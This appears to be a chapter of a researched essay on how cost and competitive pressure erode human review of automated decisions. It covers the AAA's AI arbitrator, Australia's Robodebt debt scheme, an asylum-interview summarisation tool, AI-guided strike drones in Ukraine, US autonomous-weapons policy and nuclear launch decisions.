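The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit that administers arbitration cases, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool handles only two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents, without a hearing. For example, a subcontractor might claim $20,000 for installing drywall, while the main contractor says the work was defective. Both would submit the contract, invoices, emails and photographs.

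*AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes how the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) software reads the submissions, identifies the issues and summarises the case. The parties check this work before the software drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before it becomes final. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reported that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with arbitrators' help.

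It is hard to say whether the system is better than an arbitrator, because it was trained on past awards, which show only what human arbitrators decided, including their mistakes. Lenders eventually learn whether a loan defaulted, but no later event shows whether the drywall was really worth $20,000. The AAA could check whether the software agrees with arbitrators as often as they agree with each other, as Utah did with its reviewing doctors. That would show whether the software decides cases as a typical arbitrator would, but not whether it decides them well.

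The human arbitrator's review could also become nominal, because the arbitrator starts from a finished draft. Radiologists and hospital clinicians did much worse when they started from a wrong suggestion. Arbitrators can spend less time on the review when the parties pay less for it.

### A saving that both sides must want

The AAA has promoted the service as faster and cheaper. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes it as a response to customers who want cheaper arbitration. Few customers had used it by the spring. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that it hadn't issued any awards as of March 2026, more than four months after the launch. Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that many lawyers were enthusiastic about the idea but didn't want to be the first to use it.

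The slow start makes sense given how little each side can save. Small construction disputes typically go to a single arbitrator for a fixed fee, according to *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* (Evenchik, Brauer and Martin, 2025). If the fee for a $20,000 dispute is $3,000, the AI version costs $2,000 and the parties split the bill, each saves $500, or 2.5% of the amount in dispute. Ignoring any savings on lawyers and time, a party should then refuse the AI if it thinks the AI would lower its chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points.

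Both parties have to agree to AI arbitration, and whatever improves one side's chances reduces the other's. If both believe that the software favours main contractors by three points, the subcontractor will refuse, even if that belief is wrong. With the same fees and a $5,000 claim, each side could tolerate a bias of ten points against it, so the smallest disputes should move to AI first.

The main difference from finance is that someone already in a dispute can change arbitrators only if their opponent agrees, and by then the opponent may distrust anything they suggest. A borrower who finds a cheaper lender can switch on their own, as can an investor who dislikes a fund.

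Parties can agree to use an AI arbitrator more easily before they have a dispute. A contractor and subcontractor signing a contract don't know what they might later argue about or who would benefit from any bias in the software, so both can focus on the lower fee. If the AI arbitrator spreads, it will probably spread through new contracts, and the cases will arrive a year or more later, once some of those projects go wrong. The lack of awards by March therefore doesn't show that customers had rejected it.

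In 2026, the AAA also introduced its Resolution Simulator, which one party can use without the other's consent to get a non-binding AI decision, according to BriefGlance's *AAA's AI Arbitration Platform Wins Awards, Signals Shift in Dispute Resolution*. If the subcontractor's simulation results in a $12,000 award and the contractor's gives a similar figure, they may settle for about that much without a human arbitrator seeing the case. Software could take work from arbitrators this way even though its decisions aren't binding.

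### Consent and the human signature

The AAA keeps a human reviewer by choice, but the law makes that choice attractive. An award is worth little unless a court will enforce it when the loser refuses to pay. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, American courts enforce awards unless there was something like fraud, bias or serious misconduct, or the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties had granted. A court won't normally overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong.

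If the parties clearly agreed to the AI process, the loser will find it hard to object later that software drafted the award. Their agreement also makes mistakes hard to correct. A defendant can appeal a bail decision, but someone who loses in arbitration because the AI misread an invoice may have no remedy once the human arbitrator has approved the award. The arbitrator's review is the last proper check, so it matters a good deal whether the arbitrator reads the invoice.

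Awards made without any human involvement would be riskier still, especially across borders. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, under which their courts enforce each other's awards. A court can refuse if the procedure didn't match the parties' agreement, or if enforcement would violate its own country's public policy. French law allows only natural persons to serve as arbitrators in domestic cases. A company that might need to collect an award in several countries therefore has good reason to pay for a human to sign it, even if it trusts the software. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) advises parties in international disputes to manage the risks of using AI tools like the AAA's.

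### Who gets to leave

So far, arbitration hasn't moved towards automation faster than courts have, even though its parties can choose their forum. The mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied has used risk scores since the mid-2000s, and Kentucky's judges have had to consider them since 2011. The AI arbitrator had not issued an award as of March 2026. It does more of the job than a risk score, though, because it drafts the whole decision instead of only informing one.

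Arbitration could still automate much faster than the courts. A state would have to change its statutes, and possibly its constitution, to replace a bail judge with AI. Some courts have also been more cautious than reported. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cited reports that Estonia was building an AI judge for claims under €7,000, but Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it had no such project. An arbitration provider needs only new rules and customers willing to put them in their contracts. Quinn Emanuel reported that the AAA expected to extend its AI arbitrator to other kinds of cases later in 2026.

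The strongest pressure would probably come from companies that write the contract for both sides. For most people who accept an app's terms, the company effectively chooses the arbitrator, and under many providers' rules it also pays most of the fees. This became expensive for DoorDash, the American delivery company, when thousands of its couriers filed claims at once. In February 2020, federal judge William Alsup ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 of them, which meant paying about $9.5 million in fees, or roughly $1,900 each. By then DoorDash had put a different arbitration provider in its new contracts.

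A large customer left one provider for another partly over cost, which is the kind of exit that finance depends on. If an AI arbitrator had handled those claims for $100 each, DoorDash would have saved about $9 million. A provider that insisted on careful human review would have had trouble keeping such a customer. Judges can strike down a contract that is too one-sided, and cheap arbitration might reduce the saving by encouraging more people to file claims. But the couriers would have had little say in whether a person read their case. The AAA requires both parties to agree to the AI, which protects a subcontractor who can negotiate but would do much less for someone who agreed by tapping a button.

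## Welfare debts in Australia: automation without competitors

Unlike DoorDash, which could switch arbitration providers, Australians who lose their jobs can't take their benefit claims to a competitor of Centrelink, the government's benefits office. Yet from 2015 the department that ran Centrelink stopped having officers check most suspected overpayments and let software claim the money back, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

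### What officers used to check

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone with no earnings gets help when they need it. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, while employers reported annual pay to the tax office. Centrelink had compared the two sets of figures since 2001, according to *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) by Browne and Brumby-Rendell, the lawyers in the lawsuits that ended the robo-debt scheme.

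Under the old procedure, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of a later public inquiry, describes how an officer read the file and contacted the person to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Officers averaged a person's income over a longer period only in limited cases, and often with the person's agreement.

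Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing the ones most likely to involve a large overpayment. In November 2014 an official reported that the computer had found 260,000 mismatches for a single year and that there were enough staff to review about 30,000, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated how senior officials and a minister had handled the scheme. The department had 866,857 unexamined mismatches from three earlier years, which would have taken its officers about 29 years to review at 30,000 a year.

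The law required the right fortnightly figures, which the department got through officers' checks. It didn't require an officer to make these decisions the way it requires a judge to decide bail.

### A year's pay divided by 26

Under Robodebt, the software wrote to people about a mismatch and told them to explain it online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't prove what they had earned, it divided their pay evenly across the period the employer had reported:

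assumed fortnightly income = pay reported for the period ÷ number of fortnights in the period

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or $26,000. (All sums in this section are in Australian dollars, and the financial year starts in July.) She then loses her job, earns nothing until the end of June and reports this correctly. Her benefit is $500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

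| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | None | $500 |
| Benefit due after averaging | None | $50 |

She owes nothing, but the software calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. It could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to $6,435.

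If her employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the software would have averaged her pay over those months and found no debt. But employers could give the whole financial year as the period. Exact dates wouldn't have helped Deanna Amato, whose case ended the scheme, because she had the same employer all year and went from full-time to casual work partway through. Averaging overstated her income almost fourfold for the six fortnights in which she received a student benefit. Centrelink claimed about $3,200 from her and took her tax refund of more than $1,700. When it finally asked her employer for payslips, it found that it had overpaid her by $1.48. Later calculations, which her lawyers obtained through a freedom-of-information request, showed that Centrelink had underpaid her by about $480.

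These errors tended to go in the government's favour. People claim benefits mostly when they earn little, so their average earnings over the year are usually higher than their earnings while on benefits. The department's own analysis in 2014 found that averaging increased debts by about 13%.

The scheme also made it hard for people to correct a mistake. It checked income going back about five years, though Centrelink's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could expect the software to average the income of most of the others.

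In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. It now contacted about as many people in a week as its officers had reviewed in a year.

### What it cost

According to the federal judge Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, but averaging alone couldn't establish who, or by how much. In 2020 the government promised to refund the money and cancel the debts. Murphy then approved a further $112 million to settle a class action.

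In July 2023, a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the proposal had misled the cabinet by leaving out averaging and saying that officials would calculate overpayments the same way as before. The commission also heard of people who had killed themselves after receiving a debt.

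The commission's work uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026, another federal judge approved up to $475 million in extra compensation and up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Many can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment if they lost more. The new settlement also covers some people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The last payments are expected to go out in July 2028, according to estimates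 before the court.

The government had expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Instead, the scheme cost it $565.2 million, according to Eureka Street's account of the commission's report. The New Daily puts the cost at more than $2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. That figure overstates the loss, because the government was never entitled to much of the money.

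### Five years of warnings

The government had good evidence against averaging before the scheme began, and it kept getting more.

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Policy staff and lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging didn't fit the law, or might not | Took a proposal to cabinet that didn't mention averaging |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reported false debts, and the main council of welfare charities complained to the minister | Defended the scheme in public and made technical improvements |
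| By the end of May 2017 | A tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases | Recalculated those people's debts and kept averaging everyone else's |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging couldn't prove a debt in a case before the Federal Court | Recalculated that person's debt as zero |
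| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached a similar conclusion about averaging in general | Stopped raising debts from averages alone in November |

Delayed feedback therefore explains little of what happened. A false debt could come to light within weeks if the person still had their payslips. The royal commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the beginning of 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

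People couldn't leave for a competitor, so they could only complain, and the department could settle each complaint without changing the rule. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt of about $3,700 in the Federal Court in February 2019, Centrelink reduced it to about $600 within a week and later to nothing. The government then argued that, with no debt left, the court had nothing to decide. People who hadn't sued still owed whatever the software had calculated.

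The tribunal's decisions had little effect for a similar reason. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings, and the department didn't appeal to the second level, where the cases would have become public. The royal commission found that this had shielded the Department of Social Services from bad publicity, The Canberra Times reported. Unlike a lender's accounts, Centrelink's didn't reveal the mistakes, because they recorded false debts as money owed to it.

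The tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the false debts, according to Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, in an interview with the University of Sydney (2023). Only 1.1% of debts went through the department's formal internal review, and some reviewers there used averaging again. People who appealed often won. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reported that the tribunal had set aside 960 Centrelink debt decisions in a year in which people lodged 2,699 appeals. Those figures cover every kind of Centrelink debt and, like insurance appeals, can't show what share of all decisions were wrong, but they were a good reason to check a random sample of decisions.

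The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and was satisfied that its rules followed the law. He relied partly on what the departments told him. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct, but said there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove a crime. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

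### Savings in place of rivals

The finance comparison would not have predicted Robodebt. Centrelink's r, like a court's, was about zero, so competition gave it no reason to drop human review. Review still collapsed soon after the full launch because the government wanted the savings.

The projected savings depended on removing the officers. The plan was to recover $1.1 billion from the 866,857 unexamined mismatches, or about $1,270 from each. Officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years, so the remaining ones probably contained much smaller overpayments. Many would have recovered less than an officer's time cost. Software made these small overpayments worth pursuing, as it had made small refusals worthwhile for Cigna, and averaging made them look larger.

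Government budgeting made the scheme look even better. The 2015 budget could count the expected savings immediately, while refunds didn't start until July 2020 and the larger settlement came six years after that. By then the government had changed, and taxpayers paid the compensation. The department could rely on public funding throughout, whereas a private lender with similar losses might have run out of money, or its investors might have replaced the management.

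Competition for votes may have added to the budget pressure, but it worked quite differently from a bank losing borrowers to a cheaper bank. Scott Morrison, who became the minister responsible in December 2014, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". This probably helped the proposal reach cabinet so quickly, but officials had begun developing it almost a year earlier because they had more mismatches than staff to check them. Elections also give a government little reason to keep reviewers if most voters never receive a debt letter.

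The department also imitated the tax office a little. In an April 2014 email, one of the officials behind the idea suggested referring to the tax office's model to help colleagues think it through. Nothing suggests that the department feared falling behind the tax office.

Human reviewers may therefore be no safer in a ministry or court without competitors than in a bank. A bank that dismisses good underwriters risks losing money to rivals that kept theirs, as happened to automated car lenders for a while during the pandemic. In Australia, no other agency had kept its officers, so none could show that the officers' checks were worth paying for.

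The software that replaced officers under Robodebt was less accurate than they were, but it could handle far more cases at a much lower cost per case. It didn't use AI, and a pocket calculator could have done its main calculation. The department saved less on staff than planned, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

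Better data would have avoided much of the damage. Australia was already planning a payroll system in which employers would report wages each payday, and software with those figures wouldn't have needed to average a year's pay. It might well have been reasonable for an accurate automated system to replace many of the officers' checks, but the government removed the checks before it had one, so their removal is poor evidence that the software was accurate.

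### Would European law have stopped it?

None of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would require an official to approve every automated decision. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, published rules and algorithms, a clear way for people to seek review, and a body to audit the systems. It also recommended that the departments track important tribunal rulings and that the tribunal publish them. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, at least in principle.

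European law goes further in protecting a human role. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

A benefits agency would normally need that last exception. If Australia had had such a rule, officials would have had to find or ask for a law that allowed automated debt decisions, and they wanted to avoid asking parliament for anything. That alone might have stopped Robodebt. But a law allowing automated decisions wouldn't necessarily have improved the arithmetic.

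An agency could try to avoid Article 22 through nominal review, with an official approving the software's debts in batches, but this might not work. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A person's involvement later in the process therefore doesn't necessarily exempt a decision from Article 22.

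Britain inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and it would cover many decisions about disability benefits.

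Outside those cases, Britain has largely replaced human review of every significant decision with human review on request. Robodebt is a discouraging precedent, because hardly anyone got a review even though the letters included notice of the right to one. The British version could work better if the notices are clear and the reviewer looks at fresh evidence, but someone who has moved house will still not see the notice. An agency could protect such people by having staff check a random sample of the decisions that nobody contests.

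The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. These duties don't generally require a person to approve each decision. They were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses such as benefits. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for many systems they already use.

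The AI Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a year's pay by 26 is such a rule. A benefits agency could therefore face stricter oversight duties for an accurate AI system than for a crude formula. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies to automated processing of any kind.

The British change and the European delay also give some evidence of whether legal requirements for human review can survive economic pressure. Britain presented its Act partly as a way to help the economy grow, and the European Commission justified the delay partly by the cost to companies and the lack of finished technical standards. Neither had to show that organisations with human reviewers were losing business to others. Expected savings were enough to weaken the British rule and delay the European one, much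 as they had been to remove Centrelink's checks.

### A summary of an asylum interview

Governments now also use AI to prepare cases for an official to decide. In 2025 Britain's Home Office published an evaluation of a tool that uses a language model to summarise the transcripts of asylum interviews. A caseworker reads the summary, which they can check against the transcript, and decides whether to grant asylum. The tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case.

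The caseworker has a much more substantial role here than anyone had in most Robodebt cases. But the 23 minutes saved are largely time the caseworker would have spent reading what the applicant said. An asylum claim can depend on whether two accounts of an arrest agree, or on a detail that seems minor until someone compares it with another document. If the summary omits that detail, the caseworker has no particular reason to look for it.

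About 9% of the summaries in the pilot contained errors or lacked references to the transcript. The Home Office removed them, so the evaluation can't show whether caseworkers would have caught those errors themselves. The Home Office could test this by planting known omissions in summaries, much as a regulator could plant wrong refusals among an insurance doctor's cases.

Asylum seekers, like benefit claimants, can't take their case to another agency. They do benefit from a quicker answer, since many wait months or years. A department under pressure to clear a backlog could use the time saved by automation to let caseworkers study difficult cases more closely, or it could raise the number of cases each must decide. If it raised the number, an official would still sign every decision but would have less and less time to read the transcript.

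## War: drone strikes and nuclear launch

Centrelink could keep a bad method for years because no other agency could take its claimants, but an army at war can lose soldiers and ground within weeks to an enemy with a better method. If finance is a good guide, this rivalry should remove people from decisions faster than almost anything in civilian life. In Ukraine, it has already shifted control of the last part of many drone attacks from the pilot to software. Nuclear powers are also rivals, and a leader might have only minutes to respond to an attack, but as far as is publicly known, they all still rely on people to launch.

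### How software finishes an attack

The most common strike drones in Ukraine are small quadcopters, which a pilot steers by radio while watching live video from the drone's camera. To stop one, the enemy transmits radio noise on the same frequencies. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away and the jammer is 100 metres away, the noise reaching the drone is about 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's signal, assuming equal power and open ground. The link therefore tends to fail close to the target, when the pilot most needs to steer. Jamming has made thousands of drones crash early, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*.

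With onboard guidance, the pilot finds a target on the screen and locks on to it. The software then looks for the target in each new image and steers the drone towards it, so the drone no longer needs the radio link. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one pilot said he struck what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and couldn't have hit it without the guidance.

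Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, which matters more on longer flights. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that find their position by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. They switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach.

There are two main estimates of how much onboard guidance helps:

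| Estimate | Hit rate without AI guidance | Hit rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a prediction) |

The first comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by CSIS, a Washington research institute that interviewed Ukrainian officers and drone makers. The Christian Science Monitor reported the second. Neither is from a controlled trial, and units may have saved the better drones for their better pilots. CSIS also counted a strike as successful if it landed within a reasonable distance of the target.

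Guidance looks worth buying under either estimate. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and guidance adds $150. At the midpoints of CSIS's ranges, guidance cuts the cost per hit from about $3,300 to $870. If the hit rate instead rises from 40% to 80%, the cost per hit falls from $1,250 to about $810.

Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 and built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. Going from 0.5% to 50% in a year would mean a selection strength of about 5.3, roughly ten times the rate at the New York Stock Exchange. But the 50% figure is an estimate of what the military wanted, and it measures the spread of AI guidance, not the loss of human decisions. Trench Art reports that AI targeting did reach short-range drones on a large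 scale in 2025, and longer-range ones in 2026.

### A cable that keeps the pilot

Ukraine's National Guard avoids jamming in a different way, by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These now make up about 70% of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. It also adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag.

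A pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles. He expected fibre-optic drones to become more common.

Jamming disrupts a drone pilot's connection, which an army can repair while still relying on the pilot's judgement. Even a perfect connection would not have let share dealers keep setting prices themselves, because people were too slow.

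A shortage of people may be harder to get around. A cable drone occupies its pilot until impact, and Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia. CSIS found that the Ukrainian military's central aim was to replace soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems. It also found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

Soldiers can leave the battlefield and still make the decisions, though. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People operated all the machines remotely.

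### What a person still chooses

In an ordinary attack with onboard guidance, a person decides where to send the drone, chooses the target and tells the software to take over. CSIS found in 2025 that people still made the decision to attack and could override the software. They can override it only while their link to the drone works. The decision to attack comes before the drone's last kilometre, which takes 36 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. If a civilian walks up to the target in that time while the enemy is jamming the signal, the pilot may not see it and can't call off the strike.

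The software's role is less clear in the Hornet, an American-designed drone that can fly more than 200 kilometres. Ukraine used over 10,000 of them against targets inside Russia in three months, and most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The article also cites a reference guide that says the Hornet detects, tracks and engages targets autonomously. But RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, describes the drones as only semi-autonomous, and *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, published by Modern Ghana, says it is very difficult to know what part AI plays in the strike. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that people still actively controlled the drones sent against high-value targets.

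The Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy, also makes a smaller drone called the Bumblebee. Its AI identifies possible targets, and the operator chooses among them. A source close to the company told Janes (2026) that it doesn't support fully autonomous target selection. A person is therefore still involved in the decision, but an operator under fire could end up approving whichever suggestion appears first.

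Ukraine may already have gone further in one test. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) cites Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, as saying that Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in a "Terminator mode" that attacked anything in a set area. Human-piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test, which Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places near Chasiv Yar.

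Small Wars Journal also reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that Kokhanovskyy wants them changed. If his account is right, the machines were already able to attack without human involvement two years ago, and Ukraine still hasn't made this routine, at least publicly.

### Quick evidence about hits, little about mistakes

An army can find out within days whether guidance improves its hit rate. A second drone often films the result of a strike. If the true hit rates are 40% without guidance and 80% with it, a unit would need only about 25 drones of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Outsiders can also track some of the strikes. RSIS cites analysts who counted 130 mid-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026.

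The footage shows whether the drone hit something, but it may not show whether a dead man was trying to surrender or whether the people in a truck were civilians. This is especially hard to tell for the pilot of a drone that arrives after an autonomous attack, since nobody was watching when the software chose the target. An army that kills the wrong person, like an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim, may bear little of the harm itself. War therefore selects strongly for systems that hit their targets and only weakly for ones that spare people who shouldn't be targets.

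Armies at peace lack even the quick evidence about hits that combat provides. During an exercise in the Philippines in April and May 2026, American forces fired Hornet drones at targets that imitated Chinese amphibious vehicles, according to Alexandrova (2026). A test like this can show that the drone hits a mock vehicle, but not that it would get past Chinese jamming and decoys.

Armies study other people's wars and copy what seems to have worked. The French research institute Ifri (2026) mapped four years of Ukrainian war technology to draw lessons for NATO. This is sensible, but Ukraine developed its methods against Russian jammers on a long land front, and a war over the Taiwan Strait would be very different. A general who waits for proof may get it only by losing, so an army may copy a method that doesn't suit it and not discover the mistake for decades.

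### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The January 2023 version requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target, and then let the software choose individual vehicles. In a Modern War Institute essay, an Army official says that the Army keeps a human in the loop whenever it uses autonomous systems, which would go beyond what the directive requires.

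The directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. Weapons that only home in on targets a person has selected are exempt from this review, as are some defensive systems that people supervise, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

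In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first, on the grounds that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. In it, he ordered projects on drone swarms and on AI agents that would help plan and carry out attacks, and told officials to write contracts that let the military use AI for any lawful purpose.

That last instruction led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Its terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these limits, and it refused. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove necessary for defence but said current AI wasn't reliable enough for them. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use and that a supplier shouldn't decide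 what the military may lawfully do.

President Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while that case continued.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It said its models wouldn't independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, this commitment is weaker than Anthropic's limit. The Pentagon's move from a supplier that insisted on a human to one with looser terms looks like competitive displacement. But the president also ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic, which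 doesn't happen to most companies that lose a sale.

Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Each armed service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon would send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and the command would begin operating by 1 October 2027, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress must authorise such a command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if it doesn't act.

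The memo tasks the command with rapidly building cheap unmanned forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. The published details do not remove the directive's requirement for human judgement. But a military with many more drones than pilots will have a reason to apply that judgement to a whole swarm at once.

Hegseth named the project that is setting up the command after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in 1415. (Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.)

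### What the Geneva conference left open

International law already applies to drones. For example, an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever weapon it uses. But no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 did not agree to negotiate one.

The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. They will decide later whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States wanted voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

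The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text got weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still said countries would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

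The experts could still produce a strong text, but the conference didn't settle what the text should forbid or how much human control it should require. Russia or the United States can also block the text at the end. Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, concludes that countries serious about one will have to pursue it elsewhere. A treaty without the main military powers might still make autonomous killing less acceptable, but it wouldn't bind the armies most likely to do it.

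Activists say drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Such strikes may be widespread by the time the experts finish their talks in 2028.

### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

A missile from a Russian silo would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15 minutes. Officials would need part of that time to check the warning and reach the president, who alone can order an American nuclear launch, while a machine could decide much faster.

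No country can learn from experience whether a machine would make good decisions about nuclear launch. There has never been a nuclear exchange to collect data from, and a country that automated its launch badly might not survive to correct the mistake. Deterrence is also hard to measure when it works, because a successful year is one in which nothing happens. A bad launch system could therefore seem to work perfectly for decades, whereas an army that buys a bad drone can lose some and try another.

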